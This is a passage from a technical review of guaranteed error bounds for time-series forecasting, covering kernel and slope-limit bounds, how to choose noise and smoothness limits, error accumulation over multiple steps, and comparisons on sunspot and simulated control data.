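The best lower end comes from σ ≈ 0.25 and the best upper end from σ ≈ 0.46. Together they give the range −0.46 to 1.92. The convex program gives the same range because the two noise assumptions are identical for one observation. In the bound by Hashimoto and colleagues, σ always equals the noise limit, as in the first row.

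With more than one observation, the energy bound is wider, as in the four-value series, because an energy limit of Nε² is weaker than a separate limit of ε on each noise value. Lahr and colleagues compared the energy bound with a 99% probabilistic bound, using random functions with a known norm of 1 and noise of at most 0.01. The energy bound was much narrower with few observations, but it stopped improving as the number grew towards 1,000, while the probabilistic bound kept shrinking and became narrower. An energy limit of Nε² allows every noise value to be +ε, a constant offset that averaging cannot remove. The probabilistic bound excludes this case by assuming that the noise averages zero given the past, and it may be wrong if that assumption fails.

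The method requires all past regressors to be distinct. It also gives some older results as special cases. For example, if the kernel's space contains only linear models with a few coefficients, and the norm limit is too loose to affect the result, the bound is the same as the one from the earlier ellipsoid around the least-squares estimate.

### Several outputs and uneven noise

*Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, March 2026) extended the approach to functions with several outputs and to noise limited to any intersection of ellipsoids. Each ellipsoid has its own σ. A single ellipsoid for all the noise gives the energy bound, and a separate limit for each observation gives the exact range of Scharnhorst and colleagues.

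This also explains why most explicit bounds are loose. Several are the same formula with all the σs fixed in advance, when the σs should differ between observations and between forecast points. Finding the best σs is not a convex problem, but Lahr and colleagues prove that any point where all the slopes are zero is a global minimum. A search that stops early still returns a valid but wider bound.

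The methods were tested on a simulated drone. The unknown function gives the drone's acceleration at each tilt angle, along two axes that tilt with the drone. Wind disturbs the measurements by up to 4 units horizontally but only 0.5 vertically, so the noise limits along the drone's axes depend on the tilt angle. The older methods accept only one limit for all the noise, so they had to use 4 throughout. In the table, a looseness of 0 is the exact bound and 1 is the bound without any data.

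| Method | Noise description | Looseness, 100 measurements | Average time | Looseness, 1,000 measurements | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full convex program | Ellipsoids | 0 | 0.66 s | 0 | 303 s |
| Search over σ, 100 steps | Ellipsoids | 0.00 | 1.46 s | 0.15 | 5.1 s |
| Full convex program | Single limit | 0.22 | 0.19 s | 0.19 | 34 s |
| Scharnhorst and colleagues | Single limit | 0.22 | 0.02 s | 0.19 | 2.7 s |
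| Explicit bound | Single limit | 0.70 | 0.01 s | 0.71 | 0.05 s |

*Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2024) gives the explicit bound. Like the bound from Maddalena and colleagues, it treats the two errors separately and adds them, but it is centred on a Gaussian-process mean with any σ the user chooses. It was by far the fastest. At its worst, with 100 measurements, its looseness was 2.09, so the forecaster would have done better to ignore the data and use the norm limit alone.

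For 1,000 measurements and a single noise limit, the algorithm by Scharnhorst and colleagues seems the best compromise. It solves the dual of the convex program, which avoids inverting the kernel matrix. Like the search over σ, it can stop early without losing the guarantee. It takes a few seconds per forecast, which is acceptable for monthly data. Slope-limit envelopes need no optimisation, so they take much less computation.

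### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026) write in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* that deterministic kernel bounds tend to be overly conservative. They keep the norm limit but treat the noise as random, which lets errors partly cancel. Whether this narrows the range depends on the amount of data, as the test with up to 1,000 observations showed, and on which bounds are compared.

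Scharnhorst and colleagues found a large difference in the opposite direction. They took 100 observations of a function with two inputs and compared the average widths of the exact range, the explicit one and a 99% bound built on a Gaussian process:

| Regressors | Noise limit | Exact | Explicit | Gaussian process, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 1 | 6.2 | 11.1 | 605 |
| Random | 1 | 14.6 | 64.8 | 643 |
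| Grid | 5 | 20.3 | 49.2 | 1,090 |
| Random | 5 | 40.0 | 312 | 1,117 |

The function varies by only about 116 over the whole region, so the Gaussian-process bound and the explicit bound in the last row were both useless here. The 99% bound multiplies the standard deviation by the norm limit, which was 1,200 in this test, so doubling the norm limit doubled the bound's width on the grid with the smaller noise limit, while the exact range widened by only 37%. This matters because a cautious forecaster will set the norm limit too high.

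The extra width of the explicit bound can change a decision. Scharnhorst and colleagues checked whether a planned sequence of control actions would keep two concentrations in a simulated chemical reactor within their limits. They could rule out a violation with the exact bound but not with the explicit one. The boxes guaranteed to contain the two concentrations had an average area of 0.074 with the exact bound and 0.178 with the explicit bound.

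## Choosing the noise and smoothness limits

The kernel bounds need a norm limit, the envelopes need a slope limit, and nearly every method needs a noise limit. If the forecaster knows these limits from outside the data, such as from a sensor's specification, the error bound is as reliable as that knowledge. If the forecaster estimates them from the data, the bound is guaranteed only if the estimates are large enough, and no calculation on the same data can confirm that they are.

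Data can contradict a set of limits but cannot confirm it. Milanese and Novara call limits "validated" when the feasible set is not empty, but they add that one can really only test whether the data invalidate them. *Lipschitz constants in experimental optimization* (2016) makes the same point about slope limits. An experimenter can raise a limit until it is consistent with every pair of measurements, but cannot prove that it is valid.

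### The smallest noise limit that fits

In the series 2, 3.6, 4, 5, each value is a times the previous value, plus noise. For a given a, the noise limit must be at least as large as the largest residual in absolute value. Raising a shrinks the first residual, 3.6 − 2a, but makes the second, 4 − 3.6a, more negative. Both have an absolute value of about 0.886 when a = 7.6/5.6, or about 1.357. The third residual, 5 − 4a, is smaller in absolute value there. So no a fits if the noise limit is below about 0.886, and exactly one fits at the smallest workable limit.

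| Noise limit | Values of a allowed | Function value | Next observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.886 | 1.357 | 6.786 | 5.90 to 7.67 |
| 1 | 1.3 to 1.389 | 6.5 to 6.944 | 5.5 to 7.944 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 to 1.444 | 6 to 7.222 | 4.8 to 8.422 |
| 1.5 | 1.05 to 1.528 | 5.25 to 7.639 | 3.75 to 9.139 |

The first row has the narrowest ranges and is the least trustworthy. It gives the function value as exactly 6.786, which is correct only if a is exactly 1.357, because any other a would require noise above the row's limit of 0.886. If a is really 1.3 and the noise is uniform between −1 and 1, the function value is 6.5, and the next observation has a 20% chance of falling below 5.9, the bottom of the row's range.

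Adding a 10% margin to the smallest limit gives 0.974, which still rules out a = 1.3. A 20% margin gives 1.063, and the range then includes a = 1.3. The forecaster can't determine from the four values alone which margin is enough.

### The boundary between contradicted and uncontradicted limits

With a slope limit in place of a formula, there are at least two constants to choose, and a larger value of one permits a smaller value of the other. If ε is the noise limit and δ is the largest error in a regressor, any two observations require a slope limit γ of at least

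(|yᵢ − yⱼ| − 2ε) / (‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ + 2δ)

The largest of these numbers over all pairs, or zero if they are all negative, is the smallest slope limit consistent with the data. Milanese and Novara plot it as a surface over ε and δ. Constants below the surface are inconsistent with the data.

Here is the boundary for the same four values with δ = 0, now assuming only that each value is some function f of the one before:

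| Noise limit | Smallest slope limit | Range for f(5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 to 7.5 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 3.7 to 5.7 |
| 0.45 | 0.25 | 4.3 to 4.8 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 4.3 |

Each of the four pairs of constants is only just consistent with the data, but they give very different ranges. In the last row, the function is constant and the noise explains all the variation. If the series follows the linear rule with noise of up to 1, f(5) is between 6.5 and 6.944, and only the first row's range includes that interval.

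To locate the boundary, Milanese and Novara evaluate the upper envelope at each past regressor and compare it with the lowest value that the noise limit allows there. No function fits if the envelope is lower at any regressor, and some function fits if it is strictly higher at all of them. If the envelope is never lower but is equal at some regressor, a function may or may not fit, because Milanese and Novara require f to be smooth. For example, with a slope limit of 1 and exact observations of 0, 1 and 0 at x = 0, 1 and 2, f would need a sharp peak at x = 1. It would then not be smooth, so the feasible set is empty. If the observations are 0, 1 and 2, the line f(x) = x fits. Both cases pass the necessary test (never lower) and fail the sufficient one (strictly higher everywhere). The distinction hardly matters in practice, since a tiny increase in the noise limit makes the inequality strict.

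### Picking a point on the safe side

Milanese and Novara then choose constants above the boundary. They divide the data into an earlier part for estimation and a later part for calibration. From the estimation data they calculate the boundary and fit a rough model of any kind, such as a neural network. They set γ to the steepest slope of that model and ε to the accuracy of the measuring device. They then choose the δ in the uncontradicted region that gives the smallest root-mean-square forecast error on the calibration data. They also use forecast accuracy to choose the number of past values in the regressor.

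For the water heater mentioned earlier, Milanese and Novara found that the smallest slope limit consistent with the data was 1.1, and they used 1.49. For the residuals from a neural network, the figures were 0.15 and 0.26. They describe both choices as quite "cautious". The choices are 35% and 73% above the smallest limits, but that does not show how they compare with the true slopes. An approximate model can also be too smooth, which makes its steepest slope too low.

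The last step of the procedure is the weakest, because forecast accuracy often contains no information about the limits. If δ is the same for every observation, it cancels out of the basic midpoint forecast, so every δ gives the same calibration error. The forecaster can use the data to choose δ only if the limits differ between observations, for example if errors are assumed to be proportional to the size of each measurement.

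Raising the slope limit γ changes the forecast only until γ is large enough for the nearest past regressor to set both envelopes. Beyond that, the method repeats the observation that followed that regressor. *NSM Converges to a k-NN Regressor Under Loose Lipschitz Estimates* (2020) states the general result in its title; a k-NN regressor averages the k nearest observations. In the four-value series, every γ of 2.5 or more gives a forecast of 5 for f(5), with a half-width of γ plus the noise limit. Slope limits of 2.5 and 250 would therefore score the same on any accuracy test, though the second bound is about a hundred times as wide.

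In the sunspot example, Milanese and Novara call the choice of δ = 5 and γ = 5.5 "not very critical" because the root-mean-square error in the test years, not in a calibration period, stayed between 14.6 and 18 for the other constants they marked on the plot. But the choice is critical for the guarantee, since doubling δ to 10 would raise the minimum guaranteed error from 27.5 to 55.

Choosing constants by forecast accuracy can also favour limits that are false. A slope limit that is too low smooths the forecast, which may reduce the typical error when the noise is large, even though the real function exceeds the limit in a few places. This is sensible if the goal is only good forecasts, but a worst-case bound calculated from a false limit may not hold.

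### Why observed slopes are too low

The slope between two exact observations is the average slope of the function along the line between them, so it cannot exceed the steepest slope on that line. For f(x) = x² between 0 and 2, the steepest slope is 4, at x = 2. Exact observations at 0, 1 and 2 give slopes of 1 and 3. With observations every 0.5, the steepest is 3.5, and with observations every 0.1, it is 3.9. More data bring the estimate of the steepest slope closer to 4, but it stays below 4.

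Noise can also make the steepest observed slope far too high. If two observations are 0.01 apart and their noise values are 0.2 and −0.2, the slope between them is 40 even if the function is flat. Subtracting 2ε from the difference between the observed values, as in the formula above, makes the result an underestimate again, provided ε is right. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) uses this formula and gives conditions under which the estimate is probably close to the true limit. But the bound is not guaranteed to hold if the estimate is even slightly below the true limit.

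One remedy is to multiply the estimate by a safety factor. Huang and colleagues point out that it is difficult to choose this factor on principle because it depends on the second derivatives of the unknown function. With one input, if the steepest point lies between two neighbouring observations, the estimate falls below the true maximum slope by at most half their spacing times the largest second derivative. For x² with a spacing of 0.5, that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, which equals the gap between the estimate of 3.5 and the true maximum of 4. The forecaster can justify the factor by assuming a limit on the curvature, but this is no easier to verify than a limit on the slope.

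Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, round the estimate up to the next value on a preset grid. If each grid value is 10% above the one before, the rounded estimate is valid and at most 10% too high once the steepest observed slope has passed the last grid value below the true limit. With exact observations at random points, this happens after a finite number of observations, but the forecaster cannot tell whether it has happened yet.

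With several noisy measurements at each regressor, one can instead calculate a lower confidence bound for the slope limit. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* proves that this bound converges to the true value, and suggests reducing the confidence level so that the bound exceeds the true value more often. Because the resulting error bound depends on a probability, it is no longer a worst-case bound in the original sense.

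### Estimating the noise limit

*Nonlinear system identification in Sobolev spaces* (Novara, Nicolì and Calafiore, 2019) first estimates the slope limit, then finds the smallest noise limit that keeps the upper envelope above the lower one at every past regressor, and multiplies that noise limit by a coefficient slightly above 1. If the assumed slope limit is too high, the estimated noise limit is too low. In the four-value series, a slope limit of 1 gives a noise limit of 0.3, and a slope limit of 0.25 gives 0.45.

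*Set Membership identification of linear systems with guaranteed simulation accuracy* (Lauricella and Fagiano, 2020) describes a method that avoids this trade-off for linear systems by using longer forecast horizons. It assumes a stable system with known inputs, where noise affects only the measurements. The method starts with a guess for the noise limit that is certainly too low. For each forecast horizon, a linear program finds the smallest allowance that must be added to this guess for some linear formula to fit all the data. At short horizons, the allowance also has to cover the noise in the past outputs that enter the formula. The influence of those outputs fades as the horizon grows, until only the noise in the target measurement is left and the allowance settles at the difference between the true noise limit and the guess.

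In the simulation, the true limit for the first output was 1 and the guess was 0.7. The allowance settled at 0.3, so the guess plus the allowance equalled the true limit. The simulation used 5,000 observations, with uniform noise that often came close to its limits. With less informative data, the estimate would be too low. The method also does not suit a series like the four-value example, where each noise value becomes part of the next regressor and so affects all later values.

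Lauricella and Fagiano add safety margins at later stages, multiplying the remaining allowance at each horizon by 1.2 and part of the final error bound by 1.1. They acknowledge that an empty feasible set means a margin is too small, but that a forecaster will never know whether it is too large. They recommend repeating the check on new data, in real time if necessary. For a linear model this check is simple, because a new observation empties the feasible set exactly when it falls outside its guaranteed range.

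### Estimating a kernel norm

The norm limit has the same one-sided problem. The true function passes through exact data, so the smallest norm of any function that does so is a lower estimate of the true function's norm. In the earlier kernel example, an observation of −1 at the forecast point would raise this estimate from 1 to 3.16.

Scharnhorst and colleagues tested how quickly this lower estimate approaches the true norm, using a sum of 25 squared-exponential bumps sampled without noise at 80 random points. The estimate reached nearly the whole norm with about 40 points, and over 90% of it with a few points at the peaks and valleys. They recommend that an expert add a safety factor, but note that this offers no hard guarantee. The test function was fairly easy. A narrow spike between the sample points would have added to the norm without changing the estimate.

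Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, say that in practice people use heuristics that invalidate all the safety guarantees. They propose to extrapolate. As the sample points become denser, the squared norm of the fitted function rises towards its final value at a predictable rate, if the true function is somewhat smoother than membership of the kernel's space requires. They fit the curve

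c − b·h^β

to the squared norms, where h measures the largest gap between sample points, and take the square root of c as the estimate. A second version adds up the remaining increases as a geometric series to estimate an upper bound.

This is the best-founded method so far for choosing a norm limit, but it is of little use for most time series. It needs exact observations at evenly spread points that the user can choose, and Wenzel and colleagues exclude the popular squared-exponential kernel because the theory for it is incomplete. The estimate also comes from a curve fitted to finitely many points, so it can be too low. If the norms keep growing without levelling off, the function may not belong to the space. Most recent work on kernel bounds assumes a known norm limit, as Teutsch and colleagues do.

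### Outliers

Because a worst-case limit must cover the most extreme observation, one bad value can determine it. Suppose someone records 3.6 as 6.3 in the four-value series. The steps are then 2 to 6.3, 6.3 to 4, and 4 to 5, and the smallest noise limit consistent with the data rises from 0.886 to 3.82. An outlier affects an autoregression twice, first as an output and then as a regressor.

With a noise limit of 1, the feasible set for the altered series is empty, so the forecaster can see the error. But a less extreme outlier may leave a small feasible set that excludes the true model, as in the earlier example with one noise value of 1.4. The forecaster can delete a suspect observation or give it its own larger limit, as Bravo and colleagues do. Either choice needs a reason other than wanting a narrower bound, because deleting every observation that empties the feasible set will always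 leave data that do not contradict the limits.

If the noise is unbounded, every hard limit on it is false. The largest of 100 normal noise values is typically about 2.7 standard deviations from zero, and the largest of 10,000 is about 4. In Milanese and Novara's simulation with normal noise, the chosen constants amounted to a noise limit of 30, or 4.2 standard deviations. A normal variable exceeds that about once in 45,000 draws, so the false limit would rarely have caused problems. However, it made the guaranteed error bound at least 30, when the actual root-mean-square error was 8.9. The correct statistical model had a root-mean-square error of 7.2.

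*Beyond Bounded Noise* (2026) replaces the hard limit with a limit on the sample covariance of the noise, a measure of its average size. This limit holds with high probability, and the feasible set then contains the true parameters with that probability, even if individual noise values can be arbitrarily large.

### Changes in the process

If the correct model changes over time, old observations can rule out the model that is correct now. Suppose the noise limit in the four-value series is 0.5. The step from 2 to 3.6 requires a to be at least 1.55, while the next two steps require it to be between 1.125 and 1.25, so no single value of a fits all three. If a fell after the first step, the last two steps put the current function value between 5.625 and 6.25. Keeping a fixed and raising the noise limit to 1 instead puts it between 6.5 and 6.944. Both explanations fit the data, but their ranges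 do not overlap.

An empty feasible set can therefore mean that the noise limit is too small, that an observation is wrong, or that the process has changed. Discarding old data or loosening their limits, as Tempo proposed, guards against change but widens the ranges. The forecaster must also assume how fast to do this. Limiting how much a can change from one step to the next would restore a conditional guarantee, but the forecaster would have to choose that limit too.

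### When the feasible set converges

With random noise that stays within a known limit, feasible sets can shrink quickly. For example, given T readings of a constant with independent noise uniform between −1 and 1, the range of constants that fit has an average half-width of 2/(T + 1). For 100 readings this is about 0.02, while the standard deviation of the average reading is 0.058. For 10,000 readings the figures are 0.0002 and 0.0058. The feasible range depends on the readings whose noise is nearest to +1 and −1, and the gap between the most extreme noise value and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/T, whereas averaging reduces the error only in proportion to 1/√T.

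*Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the first proven rate at which the feasible set shrinks for linear systems whose regressors contain past outputs. Most earlier proofs treated the regressors as fixed, which does not fit an autoregression. The new proof assumes independent noise with mean zero that comes near both limits often enough, and bounded regressors that keep varying in every direction. For uniform noise and many other common bounded distributions, the size of the feasible set then shrinks roughly as 1/T. With normal noise the set does not converge, and least squares is the better choice.

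As with the envelopes, a noise limit that is too large leaves some uncertainty no matter how much data arrive. The size of the remaining set is proportional to the amount by which the limit exceeds the true noise bound.

Li and colleagues also study the smallest noise limit consistent with the data, which is 0.886 in the four-value series. It never exceeds the true limit, and under the same assumptions it approaches the true limit at a rate of about 1/T. For 100 readings of the constant, it averages 0.98. They add a margin that shrinks at the same rate, so that the total is above the true limit with a stated probability. The margin depends on how often the noise comes near its limit and how much the regressors vary, so the forecaster has to know something about these instead of knowing the noise limit.

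In simulations based on the flight dynamics of a Boeing 747, the feasible sets were smaller than the 90% confidence regions from least squares, whether they used the true limit or the estimated limit plus a margin. The proven rate worsens quickly as the number of variables grows, but the simulations did not show this effect. *On the Sample Complexity of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (2024) extends the analysis to noise confined to any convex set. Its first bound for the general case gives a much slower rate than least squares, but the method again performs better in simulations than the bound suggests.

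For nonlinear functions, Huang and colleagues prove that the noise-corrected slope estimate converges to the true slope limit if the noise limit is exactly right and their earlier conditions on the noise and the regressors hold. A forecast that uses this estimate then still converges. The proof does not apply to a series that generates its own regressors, because such a series may never reach the regions where the function is steepest, and the estimated slope limit can then stay too low forever. Huang and colleagues suggest limiting how many past observations the envelopes use, but leave that for future work.

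## Forecasting several steps ahead

The bounds so far apply to the next value. To forecast further ahead, we can apply a one-step model repeatedly, feeding each forecast back in as if it were an observation. We call these repeated forecasts. We can also make direct forecasts by fitting a separate predictor for each horizon (the number of steps ahead). Repeated forecasts need only one model, but the error in each forecast carries over into the next.

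### How the error accumulates

Suppose f depends only on the latest value and has slope limit γ, and a one-step forecast from any value misses the next observation by at most b. Let E(k) be the error bound k steps ahead. Starting a step from a value that is wrong by E(k−1) can shift f by at most γ·E(k−1), and the step's own error adds at most b. So

E(k) = γ·E(k−1) + b = b(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵏ⁻¹)

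If γ is below 1, the sum never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so the bound stays below b/(1 − γ) however far ahead the forecast goes. If γ is 1, the bound grows by b at every step, and if γ is above 1, it grows geometrically. When the regressor contains n past values, their errors combine, which lowers the threshold for γ from 1 to 1/√n, or 0.71 for two values.

For the known model y(t+1) = 0.5·y(t) + e, with |e| ≤ 1, the worst-case error is 1 for a forecast one step ahead, 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for two steps and 1.75 for three, and it tends to 2 as the horizon grows. The table also covers larger coefficients.

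| Steps ahead | Worst case, coefficient 0.5 | Standard deviation, coefficient 0.5 | Worst case, coefficient 1 | Worst case, coefficient 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.65 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.66 | 3 | 3.64 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 10 | 26.0 |
| Limit | 2 | 0.67 | none | none |

The standard deviations assume that the noise is independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Each noise value has variance 1/3, and the variances add up to (1/3)(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 4/9. The worst case is three times the limiting standard deviation because it requires noise near the same bound for several steps in a row.

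If the coefficient is known to be 1.2, the series itself can grow without limit, so the growing bound is correct. For a nonlinear function whose slope is at most 1.2, the same bound may be far too large, because the function need not be at its steepest at every step.

### Errors that partly cancel

When the regressor contains several past values, their errors are usually related. Suppose the known model is

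y(t+1) = y(t) − 0.5·y(t−1) + e, with |e| ≤ 1

The first noise value raises the first two future observations by the same amount. Its effects on the third through the second and first observations partly cancel, leaving 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 times the noise value. A forecaster who stores only a separate range for each observation loses this connection and has to allow for the second observation being at its highest while the first is at its lowest, so the effects add instead of cancelling.

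| Steps ahead | Exact worst-case error | Bound from separate ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2.75 | 8.25 |
| 10 | 3.25 | 46.75 |

The exact error tends to 3.33, while the bound computed from separate ranges grows by about 37% per step. The separate ranges form a box, and engineers call the resulting loss of precision the wrapping effect. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) explains when it makes bounds diverge. The eigenvalues of the model's matrix determine whether the true values settle down, but the width of the boxes depends on the eigenvalues of the same matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. In the example, the largest eigenvalues of these two matrices are 0.71 and 1.37 in size, respectively.

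*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) gives a more extreme example. Two variables always have the same error, between −1 and 1, and the next value of each is 0.4 times the difference between them. The errors cancel exactly, but the box still allows each variable to be off by 0.8.

Milanese and Novara simulated a realistic example, a linear sunspot model in which next year's value is 14.7 plus 1.425 times this year's minus 0.731 times last year's, plus noise. If each noise value were between -1 and 1, the exact worst-case error eleven years ahead would be about 6.9, but treating each year's range separately would give about 744.

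The remedy is to follow each noise value through the whole calculation. *A zonotopic framework for functional abstractions* (2009) describes affine arithmetic, which writes every uncertain quantity as a known number plus a weighted sum of symbols whose values lie between −1 and 1. Two quantities affected by the same noise value share its symbol, so its effects can cancel. For a known linear model, this method gives the exact worst-case error.

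However, each step adds new symbols. Replacing old symbols with a box saves memory but brings back some of the wrapping effect. Ellipsoids are another option because a known linear step turns one ellipsoid exactly into another. For nonlinear models, Taylor models use polynomials to track how variables depend on each other, but *Offline and Online Use of Interval and Set-Based Approaches for Control* (2023) notes that combining them with new measurements takes a lot of computation. The paper describes zonotopes and ellipsoids as a good compromise.

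### Using the same parameter at every step

An unknown parameter can cause a similar loss. Suppose y(t+1) = a(10 − y(t)) with no noise, a is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the current value is 5. The next value, 5a, is between 2 and 3. A forecaster who then treats a and the next value as unrelated calculates that the following value is between 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 and 0.6 × 8 = 4.8.

But the low end combines a = 0.4 with a next value of 3, which requires a = 0.6. If a is the same at both steps, the second value is a(10 − 5a), which is between 3.2 and 4.2, so the range is half as wide. If noise of up to 1 enters at each step, the range is 1.4 to 6.4 when a can change between steps and 1.8 to 5.8 when it can't. Fixing a then reduces the width by only a fifth, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the noise.

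*Exact bounds on the amplitude and phase* (2022) proves that ignoring such connections always gives a valid outer bound, as in the earlier interval arithmetic example. This bound sometimes equals the exact range. In the series 2, 3.6, 4, 5, a larger *a* raises both the next value and the factor that multiplies it in the following step, so the range two steps ahead is 6.15 to 12.03 whether or not the forecaster holds *a* constant.

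Köhler, Wabersich and colleagues (2022), in *State space models vs. multi-step predictors in predictive control*, note that standard ways of carrying parameter uncertainty forward ignore that the parameters are constant. An exact calculation is generally intractable because the forecast is highly nonlinear in the parameters. In a ten-step forecast, for example, a single coefficient is raised to the tenth power.

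### A separate predictor for each horizon

A direct predictor avoids this problem because its forecast is linear in its own coefficients at every horizon. *On multi-step prediction models for receding horizon control* (2018) uses a separate feasible set for each horizon. The forecaster calculates a guaranteed error bound from that set and selects the predictor with the smallest bound.

Terzi, Farina and colleagues prove in *Robust multi-rate predictive control using multi-step prediction models learned from data* (2021) that this bound is never larger than the bound for a linear one-step model applied repeatedly. Applying a linear model p times gives another linear formula for the value p steps ahead, so its bound cannot be smaller than that of the linear formula that minimises the bound for that horizon.

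The theorem compares both forecasts using the feasible set for horizon p, which ignores what the one-step data imply. When there is little data, this can make the range of possible values much wider. In the four-value series, the coefficient a is between 1.3 and 1.389, so two steps ahead the series will be between 5 × 1.3² = 8.45 and 5 × 1.389² = 9.65 before any future noise. A direct predictor has only two examples, in which 2 is followed two steps later by 4, and 3.6 by 5. Each contains up to 1 + 1.389 = 2.389 of accumulated noise, so the direct range is 4.03 to 10.26, about five times as wide.

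Terzi and colleagues compared the bounds in a simulation of a system whose output had to stay within ±10. The earlier controller, from *Learning-based predictive control for linear systems* (2018), carried a one-step model's uncertainty forward and had to keep its planned outputs 2.3 units inside these limits. With direct bounds, the required margin ranged from 0.7 to 2.6 units over ten steps and was below 2.3 at nine of them.

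Under random noise, whether a repeated one-step forecast or a direct multi-step forecast has the lower typical error depends on whether the one-step model is correct. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, study stable linear systems with normal noise. If the latest observation contains all the relevant information about the past, the repeated forecast has the lower error in large samples. For y(t+1) = 0.5·y(t) + e, their formulas imply that estimating the coefficient adds 1.75 times as much mean squared error to a direct two-step forecast as to a repeated one. With a coefficient of 0.9, it adds 1.06 times as much.

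If the latest observation omits relevant information, for example because of measurement error, the direct forecast has lower or equal bias compared with the repeated forecast. The repeated forecast applies the same misfit at every step, while the direct forecast minimises the error at the target horizon.

Direct predictors also need more coefficients. For a system with three state variables and one input, a one-step predictor has 12 coefficients and a direct ten-step predictor has 39. Köhler and colleagues add that separately fitted predictors can be inconsistent with each other. In a model with one coefficient, for example, the fitted four-step coefficient may not equal the square of the two-step one.

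A compromise is to fit a one-step model by minimising its errors several steps ahead. This keeps the number of coefficients small, but makes the fitting problem non-convex and guaranteed bounds harder to derive.

### Bounds for an unlimited horizon

Lauricella and Fagiano derive such bounds for stable linear systems, under the same assumptions as their method for estimating the noise limit. For each horizon up to some p, they compare the forecast from applying the one-step model repeatedly with the forecast of every direct predictor in the feasible set. The largest difference, plus an allowance for the direct predictors' own error, bounds the simulation error. This is the error against the noise-free output when the model runs on its own forecasts.

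For longer horizons, they move forward in blocks of p steps. Since the influence of old outputs fades, they assume that the coefficients on past outputs are at most Lρᵖ⁺¹ at horizon p, with ρ below 1. If the model uses n past outputs, an error at the start of a block contributes at most χ = nLρᵖ⁺¹ times its size to the error at the end. The same geometric series as before gives a bound that the calculated bounds approach as the horizon grows:

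(E(p) + χε) / (1 − χ)

Here E(p) is the bound at horizon p and ε is the noise limit. The formula holds only if χ is below 1, which is always possible with a long enough block. In the simulation, the second output had n = 3, L = 2.162 and ρ = 0.959, so p has to be at least 44. With p = 80, χ is about 0.22 and the long-run bound is 1.28 times the 80-step bound plus 0.28 times the noise limit. With p = 100, these factors fall to 1.10 and 0.10. The model is also guaranteed to be stable if its repeated coefficients stay within the assumed decay up to horizon p.

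The bounds in this simulation were fairly tight. For the horizons listed in the paper, the bounds of its preferred input-output model were 1.3 to 2.3 times the largest error on new data. But the guarantee depends on the safety margins discussed in the previous section. Without the 20% margin on the direct predictors' error, errors on new data exceeded the bound.

They also modelled the roll rate of a small tethered aircraft from flight data. A model fitted only for one-step accuracy had a root-mean-square error of 0.0477 one step ahead and 0.324 in a long simulation. Their model, fitted to the simulation error under set-membership constraints, had errors of 0.0478 one step ahead and 0.234 in the simulation. One-step accuracy was therefore a poor guide to long-horizon accuracy.

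Milanese and Novara give a condition for nonlinear systems. They split f into a stable linear part and a remainder with slope limit γ. If a disturbance to the linear part has shrunk to at most Lρᵗ times its original size after t steps, the simulation error stays bounded when

γ < (1 − ρ)/L

If the linear part is 0.5·y(t), then L = 1 and ρ = 0.5, so γ must be below 0.5. This keeps the total slope below 1, as in the simple recursion. The bound on the simulation error has one part that comes from the error in the starting values and fades with time, and another that is proportional to the largest half-width of the envelopes.

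The condition can be very strict for systems that oscillate. In their example, a simulated mass on a spring, L was 19.8 and ρ was 0.952, so γ had to be below about 0.0024. They chose 0.0024, which was consistent with the data. However, in the formula that generated the data, the true remainder has a slope of up to about 0.08 with respect to the input force. The simulation error still stays finite because the model's stability depends only on the γ used to build it, but the calculated bound is not guaranteed to hold. The forecasts were nevertheless good, and neural networks with similar one-step errors had more than three times the simulation error.

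### Sunspots eleven years ahead

Milanese and Novara compared direct and repeated forecasts on the sunspot numbers for 1870 to 1892.

| Eleven-year-ahead forecast | Root-mean-square error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Slope limit, local version, direct | 17.7 | 45 |
| Slope limit, basic version, direct | 19.9 | 45 |
| Optimal error predictor | 21.4 | 47 |
| Neural network tuned for eleven years, repeated | 23.4 | 63 |
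| Slope limit, local version, repeated | 26.6 | 65 |
| Slope limit, basic version, repeated | 27.9 | 54 |
| Linear autoregression | 32.6 | 81 |
| Neural network tuned for one year, repeated | 36.0 | 84 |

The direct slope-limit forecasts reduced the error by 29% in the basic version and 33% in the local version. Some of this gain may come from their regressors, which contained every second value from the past twelve years, more than a full solar cycle. The repeated versions used only the latest two or three values. The network tuned for eleven years used six past values and was also a repeated one-step model. Milanese and Novara trained direct networks too, but did not get satisfactory results, probably because the training stopped at poor local minima.

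The lead over the optimal error predictor is too small to be convincing. Consecutive eleven-year forecasts overlap by ten years, so 23 of them contain much less information than 23 independent forecasts. The result also depends on the constants. For the other values that Milanese and Novara marked on their plot, the basic direct version had errors of 20.8 to 25.8 in the same test years.

In simulations with the linear sunspot model and normal noise, direct forecasts had average errors of 19.4 and 18.8, and repeated forecasts had errors of 19.2 and 19.5. A fitted autoregression of the correct form had an error of 17.9. This test could hardly distinguish the methods, because always forecasting the model's long-run mean would give an error of about 18.3.

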